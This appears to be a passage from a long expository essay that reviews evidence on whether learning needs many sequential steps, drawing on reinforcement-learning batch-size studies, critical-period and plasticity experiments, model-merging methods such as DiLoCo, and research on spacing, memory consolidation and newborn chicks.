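The performance of a later version of the ProRL model levelled off after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training it from that point in two separate runs on the same hardware. One run continued with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. The other used 512 attempts at each of 128 problems, which made the batch eight times larger, and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of eight.

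| Attempts per problem | Further steps | Attempts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 14.1 million | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
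| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After 107 steps, the wide run had exceeded the narrow run's final scores on all three tests, using a fifth as many steps and about a quarter less time. It kept improving afterwards, while the narrow run had stopped improving in mathematics and its scores on logic puzzles had fallen.

Liu, Lu and colleagues explain that more attempts per update help because the model misses fewer correct answers. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so raising the probability of one correct answer can lower that of another that wasn't tried. An answer with a 1% chance will be missing from a set of 16 attempts 85% of the time, but from a set of 512 only 0.6% of the time. They proved that more attempts reduce the possible harm from missed answers, though only for a single update in a simplified model. In a simulation with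 128,000 possible answers, more attempts per update also led to faster and steadier progress. However, every simulated run had 1,000 updates, so runs with more attempts per update also had more data.

The real runs weren't matched in data either. By 107 steps, the wide run had generated 8% more attempts than the narrow run had by 535. Both runs discarded problems on which the attempts were all right or all wrong, and the wide run kept 62% of its attempts, compared with 41% in the narrow run. Going by the batch sizes, the wide run had learned from about 7.0 million attempts and the narrow run from 4.4 million. Part of the time saving came from the hardware, because chips are more efficient when they generate many answers at once, and the wide run produced almost twice as many per second.

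The differences are small too. The wide run gained 0.93 points in mathematics in 107 steps, and the narrow run gained 0.33 in 535. After about 140 hours of training, the average difference on over 10,000 test problems was a third of a percentage point. A statistical test showed that the choice of test problems was very unlikely to explain this difference, but with one run of each kind, it could not rule out luck in the training itself. Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used a single small model and tried no number of attempts between 16 and 512.

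Most importantly, both runs started from a model that had already taken 3,000 steps with few attempts per problem. The experiment shows that steps with more attempts per problem may still help after steps with few attempts have stopped helping, but not that they could have replaced the first 3,000.

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the same sequence in *Aryabhata 2* to prepare a model with 20 billion weights for Indian entrance examinations. They trained it for about 5,000 steps with groups of 8 to 16 attempts, then for about 700 steps with groups of 64 to 128. But the last phase also used harder questions, so we can't tell from the model's progress what the larger groups contributed.

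### Dividing a fixed budget

A fairer comparison fixes the total number of attempts and varies how a run divides them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, did this in about 120,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA H200 chips, with three models that have between 4 and 8 billion weights. They define the budget as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems per batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1,048,576 attempts allows 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512.

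With more attempts per problem, a model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better than with few attempts, where its early gains levelled off. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts per problem did best at the largest budgets, and using as many as 2,048 brought no further gain. The number of problems per batch mattered much less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that parallel and sequential computation are "not interchangeable", because a run needs enough of both.

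The levelling-off gives some support to the middle claim. Once the best number of attempts stops rising, and adding problems to each batch makes little difference, a larger budget has to go mostly into more updates. But the limit varied between models and with the size of the training set. When Cheng and colleagues reduced the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts at high budgets fell from 512 to 256, because the model began to overfit. A larger and more varied set of problems might allow still more parallel attempts.

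On problems that the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem again rose with the budget. It levelled off sooner than on easier problems, even though successes were rarer. With large groups of attempts, many went to problems that the model still couldn't solve. Smaller groups left room for more updates, which improved the model on problems where it had begun to succeed. More attempts per problem helped the model solve a wider range of hard problems at least once in four tries, but fewer attempts made it more likely to succeed on all four.

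These results contradict the simplest theory. For a single problem and a very simple model, Cheng and colleagues give a bound on the remaining error after t updates with n attempts each, which is proportional to

A/(n × t) + B/t

where A and B are now constants and B is much smaller than A. Parallel attempts can replace updates in the first term but not in the second. Suppose A is 100, B is 1, and the budget is 1,000 attempts. A thousand updates with one attempt each give 0.101, a hundred updates with ten attempts give 0.11, and ten updates with a hundred attempts give 0.2. According to this theory, the longest chain is always best.

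Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can make it worse at another. In their runs with the same budget, models trained with 8 attempts per problem tended to end up solving some problems nearly always and others hardly ever, while those trained with 128 improved more evenly. This suggests that more parallel attempts help partly because they keep the model from improving on a few problems at the expense of the rest.

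Cheng and colleagues also tested whether larger groups help only by giving a better estimate of the group's average score. One run made 256 attempts at each problem and used all of them in the update. A second used all 256 to calculate the average, but only 64 of them in the update. A third made and used only 64. The first run did best, and the second did about as well as the third, so a more accurate average contributed little. They conclude that the main benefit is broader exploration. But an update based on 256 attempts is also less noisy than one based on 64, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

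### Fifteen updates instead of 120

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can use fewer updates comes from a Tencent study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. They varied the number of problems per update but kept eight attempts per problem and the same number of chips. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and measured how long the model took to score about 77% on two competition exams.

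| Problems per update | Updates | Attempts in all | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch from 128 problems per update to 1,024 cut the number of updates from 120 to 15 without requiring more attempts. Ordinary training shows the same pattern below the critical batch size. The two largest batches needed 60% more attempts but reduced the number of updates to 12 and 6, so the experiment didn't reach a clear minimum number of updates. The counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, and its scores at the recorded points ranged from 76.7% to 79.6%.

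The eightfold drop in updates saved only 29% of the time, because the same chips still had to generate the same number of answers. The time saved came from generating more answers at once. A chip has to load the model's weights from memory each time it produces the next token, and it can use them for many answers in little extra time.

With 256 problems per update, the model reached the target in 60 updates when Li and colleagues raised the learning rate, but needed 100 when they left it at the value for 128 problems. The run with the lower rate took 16.9 hours, longer than any run in the table. A larger batch can do worse just because its settings don't suit it, as Shallue and colleagues had found in ordinary training.

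This may account for some of the conflicting results elsewhere. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared groups of 8 to 128 attempts on standard simulated control tasks and found that groups of 8 generally did best. Larger groups meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience, so the result may mean that successive updates matter. But the experiment kept the other settings fixed, which may have put the larger groups at a disadvantage.

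Two small experiments with language models found no clear advantage for larger groups of attempts either. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 66% of the puzzles on every one of 32 attempts after training with small groups, but only 46% after training with large ones. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a model learned to locate items on a computer screen from about 5,000 examples. Its average score was 63.4 with 4 attempts per example, 63.3 with 8 and 63.5 with 32. These results may fit the pattern Cheng and colleagues found, in which few attempts per problem worked best at small budgets.

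Li and colleagues found that it hardly mattered how they divided a batch between problems and attempts per problem. A batch of 128 problems with 8 attempts each led to about the same progress as one of 64 problems with 16 attempts each. The number of attempts per problem mattered more in the BroRL and IsoCompute experiments, but those varied it over a much wider range, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

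These experiments all start with language models that have already been trained, which limits what they can show about learning as a whole. Tencent's model could already solve competition problems before its 15 updates began, and Li and colleagues removed any problem that it always solved or never solved. Reinforcement learning may mostly make such a model choose more reliably among solutions it can already produce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found this in a model that had first studied worked solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but slightly less likely to succeed at least once in 32 attempts. When the model had not studied the worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved both measures, which suggests that the model was finding new ways to solve the problems. Nobody has yet repeated Tencent's comparison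 on a model that has to discover most of its methods, where each discovery might depend on the one before.

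## Experiments on order, early experience and merging separately trained copies

If each discovery depends on the one before, the order of experience matters, and several learners may be unable to divide that experience among themselves. The parallel runs described so far mostly avoided this problem because every processor contributed to updates of a single set of weights. Byrnes's ten copies would instead learn separately for an hour before merging. Whether that could work depends on how strongly a network's history affects it, and on whether the effects of different histories can coexist in one network.

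### Early damage that later training doesn't repair

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For the first part of training, they blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then switched to sharp pictures for at least 160 more passes through the data, so that every network saw at least as many sharp pictures as a network trained without blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times as high.

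The timing of the blur mattered as well as its length. When the researchers blurred the pictures for just 40 passes, the damage was greatest if the blur came around the 30th pass, while the network was improving fastest. A blur of the same length much later did little or no harm. Biologists find similar curves in kittens, but age-related changes in biochemistry can't explain the network's curve, because a network has no biochemistry. A falling learning rate doesn't explain it either, because the effect also appeared when the rate stayed constant.

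The kind of early experience mattered too. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered completely. Pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures contain no fine detail. They also measured how much the network's output depended on each layer's weights. Normally the middle layers mattered most, but after a long blurred period the last layer did. If the sharp pictures came early enough, the middle layers came to matter most again. After that, the balance between the layers hardly changed. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), which extends the experiment to networks with two sensors, reports greater permanent damage in deeper networks.

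These experiments show that the order of experience can matter even when the amount of good experience is the same, but they don't show that good early training has to be long. The damaged networks trained for more steps than the healthy ones, and starting again with sharp pictures would have produced a better network.

### Longer histories that make a network worse

Early training can hurt a network's later performance even when the early data is good. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a set of photographs, then on the full set. They compared these warm-started networks with others trained on the full set from random weights. Both kinds learned the training photographs equally well, but on new photographs an 18-layer network scored 74.4% with the warm start and 78.0% without it. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object,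 the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

The warm-started network had taken more sequential training steps, and all its pictures were good. Even a few passes over the first half of the data did damage. The head start did almost no harm with logistic regression, a simple method whose loss surface is convex, presumably because every path down such a surface leads to the same minimum loss.

Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh, and the final weights had little relation to those from the first round. They got better results with a simpler remedy, which was to multiply every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before each new round. This weakens the influence of earlier training without erasing it. The more they shrank the weights, the better the network tended to do on new pictures, but the longer it took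 to train.

The problem can grow over a long series of tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks thousands of small tasks in succession, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. Although the tasks didn't get harder on average, by the 2,000th the networks did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no useful hidden layers. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because it affects how well networks learn new tasks, not how well they remember old ones.

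In a second experiment, earlier training first helped a network and later harmed it. The researchers trained the network on five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, and at each stage compared it with a new network trained on the same kinds from scratch. The older network did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Reinforcement learning produced the most severe case. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million moves, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million moves it failed in every attempt, although the task had never changed. Many units in the networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at every step, a method they call continual backpropagation.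 In some tests, penalizing large weights was enough by itself.

Loss of plasticity therefore counts against long serial learning with standard methods. It is compatible with the middle claim, which sets a minimum number of steps and no maximum, but it contradicts the idea that longer continuous training makes a better learner. It isn't a general law about learners, since a small change to the algorithm largely fixes it. The warm-start and plasticity results also come from small networks, many of them trained on a succession of new tasks. A language model's main stage of training usually uses a shuffled mixture of data, so the model has less to readjust to.

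### Two languages, together or in turn

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the order in which models learn two languages, keeping the amount of text the same. They trained models with about 130 million weights on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English, going through each six times. Some models alternated between the two languages from the beginning, while others finished the first language before starting the second.

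People generally learn a second language better if they start young. The models did slightly better in English when they learned it after another language than when they learned both together. With 48 passes instead of six, the difference nearly disappeared. The models' first language also made little difference to their English grammar. In a smaller experiment with eleven first languages, models trained first on Java code did better on a grammar test than most of those trained first on a human language, though differences of this size may be due to chance.

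Even after 48 passes, however, the models quickly forgot nearly all of the first language once it stopped appearing in the training text. They retained it if some of it remained in the text alongside the second. When Constantinescu and colleagues penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language, the models remembered more of it and learned less of the second, a more human pattern. The experiment therefore refutes the view that any successful learner must lose flexibility with experience, but it is only weak evidence that evolution built the loss into people.

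A curriculum is an order chosen to help the learner, usually from easy to hard. Many entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much text as a child encounters, tried one, and most gained little or nothing. Chatbot developers do train on general text first, then on dialogue and worked tasks, but largely because the last stage has the most influence on how a model behaves, the same tendency that made the bilingual models forget. For ordinary text, there is little evidence that a model needs one particular order, which is encouraging for dividing the text among several copies trained at the same time.

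### Why averaging two networks usually fails

The obvious way to merge two networks is to average their weights, so a weight that is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. This usually fails if the networks were trained separately from the start, because they can store the same ability in different weights.

A tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units shows why. The first unit outputs a if a is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same with b, and the network's output is the first minus the second. Another network in which the two units have swapped roles produces the same output for every input. But averaging the weights of the two networks gives each hidden unit half of a plus half of b, and makes each output weight the average of 1 and −1, which is zero. The merged network therefore outputs zero for every input. Ten hidden units can already be arranged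 in 3,628,800 equivalent ways.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, examined when two copies become compatible. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and let each finish training on the same pictures in a different random order and with different random alterations. Then they tested networks on the straight line between the two results,

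w = α × w₁ + (1 − α) × w₂

with α going from 0 to 1. The plain average is at α = 0.5. If the error stays level along the whole line, the copies are linearly connected.

When the copies separated at the very beginning, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest, even though they started from identical weights. When they separated a little later, it hardly rose. Two networks trained on small photographs needed to share only the first 1.5% and 3% of training, while two larger ones, trained on the roughly one million pictures in ImageNet, needed to share 16% and 20%. Copies that separated later also had less time to drift apart, which might have explained their compatibility, so Frankle and colleagues trained two of the networks for the full length after the split and got the same result.

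This suggests that a single learner could go through a short early stage, after which many copies could continue in parallel. However, these copies had all seen the same pictures. The experiment shows that averaging them produces a model about as good as either copy. It does not show what Byrnes asked for, which was a merged model that knows things only one of the copies had learned.

### Copies that merge every few hundred steps

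DiLoCo comes closer. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this method to train one model in several data centres with slow connections between them (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, *DiLoCo*, 2023). Every copy starts with the same weights and takes H steps alone on its own share of the text. The program then averages the changes in the copies' weights and moves the shared weights in that direction, with momentum from earlier merges. All the copies continue from the new shared weights. If H is 1 and each step is a plain gradient step, this is ordinary large-batch training. If the copies merge only once, at the end, it is simple averaging.

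The main experiment used a model with 150 million weights that had already trained for 24,000 steps. Eight copies then trained for 64,000 more steps each, merging every 500 steps. The table compares them with single models that started from the same point. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Successive steps | Text read | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
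| One model, normal batch | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| One model, batch eight times as large | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, merged every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One model, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The runs in the last three rows used the same amount of text and computation. One long run produced the best model, but merging eight copies trained in shorter runs achieved 80% of its improvement in an eighth of the steps. This also did better than training with a large batch, so training the copies separately between merges was useful in itself, at least with these settings.

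Adding more copies helped less and less. Douillard and colleagues kept the number of steps per copy the same, so a run with more copies also trained on more text. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one copy to about 15.2 with four, 15.0 with eight and 14.9 with 16, and 64 copies brought no clear further gain. Even 64 copies, which together trained on 64 times as much text as one, did worse than a single model that took eight times as many steps as each copy. The middle claim predicts this result, but repeated text may be part of the reason, since 64 copies would train on about 2.1 trillion tokens, more than ten times the size of the dataset.

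Lengthening the interval between merges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised the perplexity by only 2.9%. Even in 500 steps, each copy trains on about 262 million tokens. A person taking in 30,000 words a day, at one token per word, would need about 24 years to reach that number.

The copies could also train on different kinds of text. In one version, a program sorted the text into eight groups by content and gave each copy its own group. In another, each copy got a random selection. The models were about equally good, with a perplexity of 15.02 for the sorted text and 15.08 for the random selection. For text, this is close to a yes to Byrnes's question about trucks and baking, as long as the copies keep merging and splitting again, as he suggested.

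The copies didn't need a long shared start either. Starting from random weights raised the final perplexity by only about 0.1. This is consistent with the results on linear connectivity, since regular merging probably keeps the copies from drifting far enough apart to become incompatible. Frequent merging can therefore replace a serial first stage.

### What splitting costs as models grow

In these experiments, adding copies increased the total amount of training text. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the total at about 20 tokens per weight, divided it among the copies, and merged the copies every 30 steps. With eight copies, each read an eighth of the text. The table gives the final loss relative to ordinary training.

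| Weights | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

A single copy has nothing to merge with, but it still gets the extra momentum every 30 steps, and this alone makes it slightly better than ordinary training. The harm from splitting is therefore the difference between the one-copy column and the others. With two copies, this difference shrank as the models grew and had disappeared at 10 billion weights. With four, it fell from about 2.1 percentage points at 35 million weights to 0.7 at 2.4 billion and 0.5 at 10 billion. The figures for 10 billion weights are less certain, because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones instead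 of tuning them.

Splitting also allowed larger batches. According to the fitted curves, eight copies of the model with 2.4 billion weights work best with a total batch about 3.5 times as large as in ordinary training. Because the amount of text is fixed, the run takes about 3.5 times fewer steps, but the loss is about 1% higher. Longer intervals between merges, up to 300 steps, raised the loss further, but less in larger models.

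A low loss might still hide damage that appears only when the model has to learn something new, as with the warm-started networks. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. The team used nanochat, a small open-source program that builds a chatbot from start to finish, to train a 550-million-weight model as eight copies that merged every 100 steps. After the later stages, which teach dialogue, this model scored 24.7% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing would give, while an ordinary model scored 33.0%. Returning to ordinary training for the later stages didn't help. Acker and colleagues conclude that the copies' internal representations had drifted apart irreversibly.

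However, their model was already behind before the later stages began. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's, while eight copies of the same size in the experiments by Charles and colleagues were only 0.045 behind. The two projects used different text and merging intervals, but a difference this large suggests that their model's settings were poor. If so, the failure was due more to a badly trained first stage than to merging.

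*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test from Google that found no such damage. Eight copies of a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens in total, each at its own pace, and exchanged one of 24 pieces of the model at every step. The resulting model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. It also remained competitive after further training as a chatbot.

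The same project varied the number of copies during a run. A model with 2 billion weights normally trained as four copies. When it used 16 for half of the computation, training took 38% less time and the test scores stayed the same. An ordinary model with a correspondingly larger batch scored equally well, so the saving in steps came from reading more data in parallel, not from training the copies separately. Merging too few copies at a time lowered scores. When some chips were slower than others and the program merged whichever copy was ready, often only one, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting up to one step for the other copies raised it to 37.0.

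### Copies that stay specialists

DiLoCo repeatedly merges its copies into one model, but copies can also specialize and stay separate. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) starts a new copy from existing models, trains it on one field, such as law or science, and adds it to a set of experts. The experts never exchange gradients. With the same training compute, the set predicted text better than a single ordinary model, both in the experts' own fields and outside them, and its advantage grew with the number of fields.

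Specialization was essential to this. When Li, Gururangan and colleagues gave each copy a random selection of text, the set did badly, whereas DiLoCo worked about equally well with random and sorted text. This makes sense because copies that merge regularly can build on what the others have learned, while a copy that never merges learns only from its own share of the text. If the shares are random, the result is a collection of similar models, each trained on less text than a single model would have been.

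A set of experts also falls short of a single model that has learned everything, because a question that requires both law and science may need a connection that neither expert has made. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains copies of one model separately on different subjects, then averages some of their layers, including the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. It keeps the copies' other main layers side by side as a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. Finally, it trains the combined network so that the experts learn to work together. Most of the learning happens in parallel, but this last stage still has to come after it.

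### Reading apart and acting apart

All these merging experiments used existing text or pictures. A copy's weights had no influence on what it saw next, so the copies' experiences could differ only as much as the researchers allowed. A copy that acts in the world partly determines its own experience. If one robot happens to learn to climb stairs and another learns to avoid them, only the first will go on to explore the upper floor.

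Averaging is also riskier for actions. Suppose one copy has learned to pass a tree on the left and another to pass it on the right. Both policies work, but a robot that steers by the average of their decisions will hit the tree. Averaging the copies' weights doesn't necessarily average their decisions this directly, and frequent merging could make the copies learn to pass on the same side early. But the longer the copies train separately, the more of these choices they will have made differently.

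The reinforcement learning experiments with thousands of simulated robots don't fill this gap, because those robots normally share one policy and all receive the same updates. Their experiences differ for a few seconds or minutes at a time, but they never develop separate habits. Of Byrnes's ten copies, the ones that read about trucks or watch a baking programme therefore resemble DiLoCo's copies fairly closely, but the one that builds a sandcastle doesn't, because what it learns next depends on what it has just done with the sand.

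## Evidence from humans and animals

Unlike a network saved on a disk, people gain from waiting. Someone who studies a set of facts twice will remember far more of them months later if a few weeks passed between the two lessons. Psychologists have studied this spacing effect since the nineteenth century. It looks like the best evidence for the strong claim, because the lessons stay the same and only the time between them changes.

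### The same lessons, further apart

Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, tested 1,354 people over the internet. Each person learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). The first lesson ended when the person had answered every question correctly once. The second lesson, between three minutes and 105 days later, went through the list twice and showed the right answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the second lesson. The researchers randomly assigned people to 26 combinations of the gap between lessons and the delay before the test, and between 23 and 79 people completed each one.

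On average, people with the best gap between lessons recalled 64% more than people who had both lessons in one sitting. When they only had to pick the answer from five options, the improvement was 26%.

| Delay before the test | Best gap among those tested | Extra recall with that gap | Best gap according to a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 10% | 3 days |
| 35 days | 11 days | 59% | 8 days |
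| 70 days | 21 days | 111% | 12 days |
| 350 days | 21 days | 77% | 27 days |

Cepeda and colleagues gave everyone the same number of repetitions in the second lesson, which avoided a flaw in some earlier studies. Bahrick and colleagues, for example, had four people relearn foreign vocabulary at each session until they knew it. Longer gaps led to more forgetting and therefore more relearning, so the extra practice could have produced the benefit of longer gaps.

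More time was not always better, because at every delay recall rose steeply as the gap grew and then slowly declined. The surface that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their results suggests why. A longer gap makes recall slightly worse straight after the second lesson, but up to a point it also slows the forgetting that follows. People who cram therefore know more on the day and less a few months later. So the gap makes memories last longer, which is a narrower benefit than the strong claim requires.

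Spacing also lengthens a whole education much less than it lengthens the learning of one fact, because the student can work on other facts during the gaps. Suppose a student learns new facts every day for a year. She finishes in 365 days if she reviews each set on the same day, and in 392 days if she reviews each set 27 days later, with the same total study time.

The experiment also can't separate elapsed time from what happens in the brain during that time. Over a 21-day gap, a person has other experiences and about 21 nights of sleep. Nobody can pause a person's brain for those three weeks to see whether the gap still helps.

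### What the brain does between lessons

Spacing also helps other vertebrates and even invertebrates learn, as Kornmeier, Spitzer and Sosic-Vasic (2014) point out in *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains*, so the cause is probably something basic about nervous systems rather than a human study habit. The main candidate is consolidation, which turns a fresh memory into a lasting one.

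In the 1960s, Bernard Agranoff and colleagues trained goldfish to swim over a barrier to avoid an electric shock. They injected some fish with puromycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. Fish injected immediately after training remembered little a few days later, while those injected an hour after training remembered normally. Fish injected before training still learned during the session, so they seemed to need new proteins to keep the memory but not to form it. Researchers have since found similar effects in many species, and the sensitive period can last several hours. These drugs also disturb the activity of neurons in other ways, so blocked protein production may not explain all of the memory loss.

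The usual explanation is that a neuron can quickly strengthen a connection by modifying existing proteins, but such changes fade. A lasting change requires the cell to copy genes, build proteins from the copies and get them to the right connections. Animal cells add roughly five amino acids a second to a growing protein, so a protein of 500 amino acids takes about 100 seconds to build. A cell can build many proteins at once, but this doesn't make the first one appear sooner.

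Spacing also matters in cells, and *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning* compares its effects there with those in behaviour. In 2012, Kramár and colleagues found that a burst of electrical stimulation strengthened connections in slices of rat brain up to a limit, and that a second burst strengthened them further only if it came at least an hour later. In 2002, Genoux and colleagues inhibited the enzyme protein phosphatase 1 in mice. These mice reached their best performance with short intervals between training sessions, while normal mice needed longer ones. If changing one enzyme can shorten the best interval, that interval depends on the learner's chemistry rather than on the material being learned.

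These mechanisms work over minutes and hours, whereas the best gaps in the experiment with 32 facts lasted days or weeks. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* (Smith and Scarf, 2017) makes this objection to molecular accounts and proposes that reconsolidation explains the longer gaps. When a person recalls an old memory, it can become unstable for a while and then has to stabilize again. A review after a suitable gap may therefore trigger another round of strengthening, which an immediate review cannot do because the first round is still under way. This account is plausible, but researchers understand reconsolidation's role in spacing less well than the events of the first few hours.

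Consolidation also happens during sleep. As a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire one after another, each at a particular place. When the rat sleeps afterwards, the same cells often fire again in the same order. In 2009, Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of brain activity in which this replay occurs in one group of rats. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same number of interruptions at other moments.

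Replay is a problem for the strong claim because it runs much faster than the original experience, often by a factor of ten or twenty. The brain can evidently learn from an experience without repeating it at its original speed. But replay gives some support to the middle claim, since it means that a rat's learning includes many steps that nobody would count by watching the rat run.

### Gaps and replay in artificial networks

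In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores events quickly and replays them to the rest of the brain, which learns slowly by mixing old events with new ones. Engineers use replay for a similar reason. Networks that train only on their newest experience tend to forget, as the bilingual models did, so the Atari-playing program that DeepMind described in 2015 kept its last million moments of play and trained on random samples from them. The benefit depends on which moments go into each update.

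In 2022, Tadros and colleagues tried something closer to sleep. Between tasks, they fed their networks noise instead of training data and changed the weights with a simple rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. The networks recovered much of their performance on tasks they had seemed to forget. This artificial sleep is a series of updates with no required length in hours.

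Spacing also has a counterpart in neural networks. In *Repeat before Forgetting* (2017), Amiri, Miller and Savova had a network review well-learned examples less often than ones it still got wrong. The network saw at most about half of the examples in each pass and trained faster than with the ordinary method. They measured the gap between reviews in passes through the data.

The brain model of associative memory in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* accounts for most of the relation between gap, delay and recall that Cepeda and colleagues measured in people. It relies on structural plasticity, the growth and loss of connections between neurons. A simplified example shows how this could make a gap between lessons useful. Suppose 1,000 possible connections would help to store a fact, but only 100 of them exist. The first lesson makes those 100 permanent,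 so an immediate second lesson could secure no more. During a gap, unused connections disappear and new ones grow. If a tenth of the missing 900 exist by the time of the second lesson, it can make another 90 permanent.

Those connections may take days to grow in a brain. In a simulation, they take however many updates the programmer assigns, so a faster computer gets through the gap between the two lessons sooner. If the programmer stopped the simulation during that gap, no connections would grow and the benefit would disappear.

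### Chicks in slow and fast worlds

The spacing experiments change the time between lessons. Justin Wood's laboratory has changed the speed of the experience itself, using newly hatched chicks. Chicks can walk on their first day, and researchers can raise them from hatching in a closed chamber. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* points out that this lets researchers control everything a chick sees.

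*Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (Wood, 2013) uses a method that depends on imprinting, the attachment a chick forms to something it sees soon after hatching. For the first week, screens in the chamber show the chick a single virtual object. In the second week, one screen shows that object from new angles while another shows a different object. If the chick spends more time near the original object, it must have recognized that object despite the change of view.

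In the first experiment of *The development of newborn object recognition in fast and slow visual worlds*, Wood and Wood (2016) raised each of 26 chicks with an object that rotated slowly, at a medium speed or fast, with an average of fewer than nine chicks per speed. Chicks raised with the slow object recognized it from new viewpoints and at new speeds. Chicks raised with a faster object recognized it only from views like those they had already seen, and they generalized less as the object's speed increased.

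Every chick had a week, so the chicks with the fast object saw more complete turns but learned less from them. This is close to a direct test of accelerating experience. But Wood and Wood sped up only the object and left the chick's brain at its normal speed, much as Kelso's metronome speeds up while the rest of the body does not.

According to one common theory, a young visual system learns what an object is by linking views that follow one another closely. Suppose it compares views a twentieth of a second apart. An object that turns once in 15 seconds moves by 1.2 degrees between views, while one that turns once a second moves by 18 degrees, which may be too much for the two views to look like the same thing. A chick can't take in views any faster, but an engineer training a network could use a camera that takes fifteen times as many pictures a second, so successive pictures of the fast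 object would also differ by 1.2 degrees. If this theory is right, the chick needs gradual change from one view to the next, and the number of seconds matters only because its eyes and brain work at a fixed speed.

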